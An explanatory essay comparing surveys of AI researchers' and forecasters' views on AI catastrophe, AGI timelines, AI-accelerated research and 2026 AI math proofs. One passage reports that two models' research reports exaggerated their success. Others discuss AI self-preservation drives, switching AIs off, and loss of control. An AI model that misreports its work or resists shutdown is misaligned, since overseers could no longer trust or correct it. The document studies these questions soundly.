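Wording also affects the comparison with AI engineers. The engineers' average p(doom) was 40% in a survey that ran at almost the same time. That is more than four times the researchers' mean estimate for extremely bad effects, but only about twice their mean estimate for loss of control. The engineers were not given a definition of doom, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer. Maya's estimate of 5% would be typical of an AI researcher.

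The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad effects was 5% in all three surveys. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and then fell to 9% in 2023, so researchers did not become steadily more worried about catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 and found a median of 2%. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, the share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

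However, the researchers did not treat extinction as AI's main danger. When 1,345 of them rated eleven scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The scenario in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly ranked seventh by the share who said "extreme concern", just below biased AI systems making injustice worse. If AI Impacts had made researchers choose one danger, as Stack Overflow did with programmers, many who gave extinction a 10% chance would probably have chosen something else.

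Of 671 researchers, 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could think most popular fears are confused and still give extinction a 5% chance for different reasons.

### Did the questions lead respondents towards alarming answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the survey in *Scientific American* in January 2024, saying that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted.

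This is a good objection to some of the results. A researcher who thought HLMI impossible still had to say how good or bad it would be, because respondents could not skip that question. If another researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing and a 10% chance of extremely bad effects if it did, the survey would record 10%, although this person's overall estimate of extremely bad effects from HLMI was only 5%. The same problem affects the questions about faster progress and vastly better machines.

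But the three extinction questions did not assume HLMI. They were directly about future advances in AI or humans' inability to control it, and the answers were higher on average. So the assumption can't be the main reason researchers gave extinction a substantial probability. Grace also points out that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

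People may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In a separate study of college graduates, Karger and colleagues gave some participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the usual way.

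Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny probability. This is persuasive for the higher answers but less so for 5%, which some people may use to mean "small, but I can't rule it out". The shares who gave at least 10% are therefore better evidence of serious concern than the median is.

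### Did worried researchers respond more often?

Since 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not respond, critics have suggested that those who did were unusually worried about AI. Grace replies that most people could not have known what the survey would ask, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, but they could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third of those mentioned extinction.

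Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, so the shortage of industry researchers probably made little difference. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one researcher in ten was a woman. In the 2016 survey, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,740 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,530 citations for non-respondents.

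In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but researchers who held this view may have been more likely to respond. If only half of the researchers contacted held it, those who did must have been about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That is quite possible, so the true median could be somewhat below 5%. If only one in ten held it, those who did must have been about twelve times as likely to respond, which is very hard to believe given the vague invitation and the $50 reward. The survey is therefore strong evidence that concern extends well beyond a small minority of AI researchers, but weaker evidence for the exact median.

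Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. Only 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had given it little or very little thought still gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Probably few of them took part because they were worried about AI.

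This does not rule out the opposite bias, in which researchers who find such questions silly or harmful refuse to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One was concerned that focusing on long-term risks would draw attention away from present-day problems. Twelve people are too few to show how common this attitude is.

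Grace's defence is also weaker for 2022 than for 2023. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 of the 738 gave usable answers about the long-run effects of HLMI. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% in 2023. If unworried researchers were more likely to give up partway, that could explain part of the difference.

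Even without any bias, the researchers' 5% estimate would cover more than human extinction, because the questions also included permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes. Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total, and some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

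## Expert forecasts in 2025 and 2026, and what has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025, providing more recent forecasts than AI Impacts'. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when they would agree, assuming they do, was 2050. Some of the panel's other forecasts already look too cautious, especially those about mathematics.

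### Who sits on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, whereas AI Impacts contacted recent authors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Where the institute mainly looked for them | Experts |
|---|---|---|
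| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors and authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
| Industry staff | Contributors to leading AI models and employees of well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Leading economists, including highly cited authors on AI and technology | 68 |
| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 119 |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

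The institute gives its four expert groups equal weight, so economists and policy researchers make up half the weight in a typical headline figure. Forecasts from "LEAP experts" therefore come from a different mix of people than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's expanded lists, 280 took part. That is 7%, about half of AI Impacts' response rate in 2023. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those first invited. Employees of top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, the results hardly changed, though other differences may remain.

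Computer scientists and industry staff gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups are small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate disagreement. If half the computer scientists held some view, the share of industry staff who held it would have to be about 16 percentage points higher or lower for the difference to be significant.

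The industry staff are not a sample of programmers either. Many of them are well-known researchers, judging by the median of 9,100 citations among the 59% whose counts are available.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes at all

The survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

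Panellists first estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then assumed that this would happen and estimated when. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

The institute summarised this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which omits the assumption that AGI will occur at all. If a friend has an 80% chance of coming to dinner, and a 50% chance of arriving by eight if she comes, the chance that she arrives by eight is 40%. Similarly, multiplying the chance that AGI ever occurs by the chance that it occurs by a given date if it does gives a rough overall probability for that date.

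| By the end of | Chance, assuming most panellists agree before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The middle column would have to reach 62.5% for the overall chance to be 50%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the panel's overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the median for each question may come from a different person. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 90%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The approximation is much better if the experts who think AGI is most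 likely also expect it soonest, which seems natural. It is exact if the experts rank in the same order on both questions.

LEAP's date for AGI, the late 2050s, is about ten years later than AI Impacts' 2047 date for HLMI, although HLMI, which includes physical tasks, is in most ways the harder standard. One possible reason is that LEAP asked about agreement among panellists, who might argue for years over whether a system qualifies. Another is that economists and policy researchers get half the weight, though their forecasts on other questions were similar to those of the other panellists. The institute did not separate the groups in its summary, so it is unclear when LEAP's computer scientists expect AGI.

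The same survey included a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of human beings. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%. This may be the closest thing in LEAP to a question about the singularity, since it is hard to imagine AI below human level having that large an impact. They gave level 8 the highest probability, 35%. Experts who had also answered the question in summer 2025 raised their expected level slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06.

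### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In the first LEAP survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

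But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that this is different from the chance of each scenario. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to do so by mistake or out of stubbornness if it doesn't. The average vote she should expect is 34%, but the most likely result is 10%. She could defend either answer, though neither equals the 30% chance she gives to rapid progress.

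By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction makes the report accurate, but it doesn't establish what respondents meant. At least one panellist admitted misreading the question, and many others likely also gave the probability of the scenario itself, because that is the more natural thing to ask for. The 23% is therefore unreliable under either description.

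The institute sensibly asked about votes because it pays prizes for accuracy and can count votes in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how rapid progress has been. The 2026 question about AGI can also be settled by counting votes, and it avoids the confusion because panellists gave the probability of a definite event, a majority vote.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expected no progress had no better option than "slow". One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so futures with less progress than the slow scenario also counted as "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. This is a fair defence of the question, but it means the 28% combines people who expected steady improvement with people who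 expected almost none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the same scenarios, this time as assumptions. Experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 assuming slow progress to 2030, and 5% and 10% assuming rapid progress. Without a reliable probability for each scenario, nobody can combine these into one estimate, but the panel's overall figure for 2100 presumably lies between 2% and 10%.

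That is close to the 5% or 10% that AI Impacts found for extinction or disempowerment, but the events differ, because humanity could permanently lose control to AI without mass deaths. An engineered pandemic could also kill a tenth of humanity without causing its extinction.

### What the panel expected of AI research

AI now does part of the research at AI companies, and people who study these companies disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes both views. Some see this as the first stage of fully automated research, which could make AI improve very rapidly. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used.

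The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, designed to collect forecasts about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. The results are mostly indirect evidence about that mechanism. The median expert expected the share of recent entrants among new hires at top technology companies to stay near 7% until 2040. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, up from $14.2 million, and the capacity of the largest data centres to grow 2.6-fold from its 2024 level. A company that had automated its research might hire few beginners, but so might a company in a recession. These figures don't measure how many experts expect AI to set off an intelligence explosion.

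The most relevant forecast was about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader of the institute's post noted that this was only five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models together had already solved three. The jump was smaller than it looks, but the forecast was still far too low.

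The panel was closer on a later question about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The forecasters were nearly right about the size of the improvement, but they expected it to take eight months instead of three weeks.

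### Mathematics came early

The Millennium Prize problems are seven math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. AI Impacts' respondents had given AI an even chance of being able to solve one by about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

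AI solved one within a year of that survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Computers have checked both proofs. The Riemann proof involved more human guidance, but it easily meets LEAP's standard of substantial help.

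A single event can't refute a 10% forecast, since one in ten events given that chance should happen. Some panellists had also given low numbers for a reason unrelated to AI's ability. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and they thought this ruled out the earlier dates. On their reading, a proof from September 2026 could not count before September 2028.

Still, there had been a similar surprise the year before. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. If 8.6% and 10% had been well-judged odds for two unrelated events, both would have happened less than 1% of the time. (This exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the tournament produced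 forecasts on 172 questions and people remember the surprising ones.)

A quarter of LEAP's experts, however, had given this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Many of those with high estimates cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year to 18 months. The problem was Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although a competitor published first.

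The proofs are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI at mathematics, but weaker evidence that their dates for everything else are too late. They don't show that HLMI will also arrive 24 years early. AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI to come before the proofs, but the proofs came first, so the respondents evidently misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof, which is not true of running a company or nursing a patient.

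### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on the first stage of an intelligence explosion comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. The main result, as quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

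METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

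Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to say by how much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had an interest in appearing to make fast progress. However, METR takes no payment for its work and had criticised the company before. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff.

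Staff estimates were again much higher than the measured speed-up. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the measured speed-up. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work and didn't help with the other half, they would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

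Even forecasters who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's range starts at 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's.

AI Impacts defines an intelligence explosion as a more than tenfold speed-up within five years, so a doubled pace does not yet qualify. The pace would pass that mark in the fourth year if it doubled every year, but would never reach it if it stayed at double. METR saw no sign of obstacles that would stop progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times.

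*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, points to one obstacle. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%. Both models' reports exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

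The two findings are compatible because people at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so AI can double the pace without having good research ideas of its own. An explosion would probably require AI to have such ideas. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and Anthropic's unreleased models may already be better at making them than the models Epoch AI tested.

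### What laboratory leaders expect

The leaders of AI laboratories give much earlier dates than LEAP's experts. In August 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years (2030 to 2035). By October 2026, he expected it in two or three years (2028 or 2029), according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance in November 2026 that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The LEAP figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

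Different definitions explain some of this gap. Judging by its name, Minimal AGI is probably a lower standard than outperforming 90% of professionals in every office occupation. Timing matters too, because LEAP's experts answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs and before METR's report.

Laboratory leaders also know things that most panellists don't. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rose when METR included unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. But leaders have money and reputations at stake, and their forecasting record is mixed. Hassabis's forecast about Navier–Stokes did well, but Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrongly thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

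Their predicted dates are a poor guide even to what people in the industry think. In 2025, forecasts from the industry staff in LEAP's surveys were hard to tell apart from the economists', even though about a quarter of those staff work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

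## Surveys in which AI researchers seem less concerned, or divided

When AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But when a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. In another survey, most respondents doubted that bigger versions of current AI systems would ever become AGI. Researchers in a fourth survey were divided over whether advanced AI would be a tool or something with drives of its own.

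### An open question about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,260 responses that UCL collected in June and July 2024. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, then emailed a random sample of 99,516. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses analysed come from 4.3% of those invited. The AI Impacts survey in 2023 had a response rate of 15%.

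The UCL sample is also broader than the AI Impacts sample. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows the four most common worries and the five that come closest to a worry about superintelligence.

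| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, points out that more people worried about control or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The difference was only about 20 people. Karanam sorted most of the answers and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement.

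The last five categories in the table add up to 12%. Since one answer could fall into several categories, between 4% and 12% of respondents mentioned at least one of these five. Some of them were probably not thinking of superintelligence. For example, one answer under "alignment and control" was about making important decisions with AI that might not share our interests, which could happen with today's systems.

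### Why 3% and 5% can both be true

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and be almost certain that fake videos will damage elections. She would probably tell UCL that misinformation worried her most, and give AI Impacts the 5% figure. If every AI researcher shared her views, the median estimate would be 5%, and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

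Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, so people may not mention a risk they take seriously. For example, few homeowners will say fire if you ask what worries them most about their house, but most of them have insured against it.

Offering a list of answers can have a large effect. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 75% of those who answered the ethics questions considered misinformation one of the most pressing challenges, and 59% chose privacy (AAAI, 2025). In the UCL survey, 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. The samples differ, and AAAI's respondents could choose several challenges, but the 4.0% doesn't mean that AI researchers don't care about privacy.

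If a list raised the figure for existential risk by the same factors, 29% to 50% of UCL's respondents would have chosen that risk. This is only an illustration, because a list might raise the figures for some worries much more than for others.

Asking for a probability has the opposite problem, since it can produce numbers from people who had never thought about the question, whereas someone who writes "human extinction" in an empty box clearly thought of it themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Thomas Dietterich made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, saying that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis.

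The 3% is therefore good evidence that few AI researchers rank extinction as their top worry. It is weak evidence of how many consider extinction a serious possibility, and AI Impacts' results are better evidence of that. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong an answer to whether researchers are concerned at all.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI or give a date, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of the distant future, but people who expected AI to stay a normal technology would be unlikely to call AGI inevitable.

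About 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of other researchers. Even if the 5% applies to each worry separately, at least nine in ten of those who considered AGI inevitable named something else. So a researcher's greatest worry is a poor guide to whether they expect AGI.

In the survey reported in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. People who hold the majority view can still think the risks are high. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. UCL's respondents also thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than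 its benefits.

The answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that UCL ran its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, researchers may have become more worried about advanced AI, or about its effect on jobs, which would put existential risk lower on the list.

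### What three-quarters of AAAI's respondents doubted

AAAI published its report, written by a panel of 24 researchers, in March 2025. The accompanying survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means using more computing power, more data and larger models.

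The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter match whole numbers of people out of 160, so about 160 people probably answered that part. If the questions about AGI drew a similar share of respondents, the 76% is based on between 150 and 260 people. Even with a sample that small, chance alone is very unlikely to produce 76% if only a minority of researchers held that view. But people who choose to answer questions about AGI may have stronger views on it than their colleagues.

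Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* mistakenly gives the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents. It also reports that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality. However, AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter with that result, states that only 36% of respondents answered the questions on the topic. The 79% is therefore about 135 people, and the chapter warns that those who answered had selected themselves.

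Live Science also narrowed the question to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. AAAI had asked about current approaches in general, so respondents were rejecting a broader claim.

Researchers can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AGI soon, so the result isn't a forecast that AGI is far away. For example, a researcher might think there is a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2040 and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that someone will find the missing idea by then. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040 would be 60% (20% plus half of the remaining 80%), but she would tell AAAI that scaling was unlikely to work, as would someone who thought AGI was impossible.

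The 76% does count against one argument for early AGI. Computing power has grown at a fairly steady rate, so someone who thinks AGI requires only more of it can estimate a date by extending the trend. Most of AAAI's respondents evidently thought something else was missing, and nobody can predict from a trend when a new idea will arrive. This makes their forecasts more uncertain, but not necessarily later.

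The answers also don't show whether scaled-up systems could be dangerous or help start an intelligence explosion, which doesn't have to begin with AGI.

Respondents did have ideas about what was missing. About 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules of logic. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, would not be enough on their own. (RTInsights and Live Science managed to find "cautious optimism" and a "dead end" in the same survey.)

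Researchers were less divided in their preferences about AGI than in their theories about it. When required to choose between two priorities, 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. Because they had only these two options, the 77% could include people who feared AGI, people who considered it a waste of time and people who wanted useful products.

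#### How the doubts look after 2026

In early 2025, many people thought AI progress was stalling. Live Science wrote that recent models seemed to have stagnated and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told the site that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive".

The stall did not last. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. Its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The estimate that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic now looks doubtful too, because language models did much of the work of finding those proofs, although symbolic software checked them.

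The 76% could still be right, since the successes in mathematics don't amount to AGI. It is also unclear what would prove them wrong. The models of 2026 are still neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, so they look like scaled-up versions of earlier ones. But developers have also trained them to reason at length and work as agents, and a sceptic could call these the new ideas that scaling lacked. A supporter of scaling could reply that reasoning models were already a current approach in 2025, since AAAI's report described them as an active area of research.

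But the progress since then is evidence against the sceptics, because it shows that methods close to those of 2025 could go much further than many of them expected. The 76% figure predates that progress, and a repeat of the survey might well find a smaller majority.

### Two views of advanced AI

In the third survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind such disagreements by asking 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. Most of the 1,090 people invited had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field was also part of.

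Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher standard than in most surveys.

| Statement | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
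| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
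| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' answers differed from the other groups' on almost every statement, while academics and people in industry gave similar answers. But the groups are tiny, probably seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, judging by their averages, which are all exact multiples of 1/7 and 1/14 respectively. The small differences between academics and industry are therefore not worth interpreting.

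Field found that people who thought AI would remain a tool were more likely to think that we could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AI will develop drives of its own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the "controllable tool" view also tended to want AGI sooner.

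Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. For instance, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both is reasonable for someone who thinks newspapers exaggerate a danger that specialists should still study.

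### How few knew the basic ideas of AI safety

Field asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

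More people knew about the alignment problem, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well and a third having at most heard of it. Only 23% had a good knowledge of scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. For coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, the figure was 8%.

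Specialist terms are often unfamiliar outside their own area. More than 40% of the same respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields or empirical risk minimisation, two concepts from ordinary machine learning. At least 14% also accepted an important part of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and 63% did not know what instrumental convergence was.

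### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

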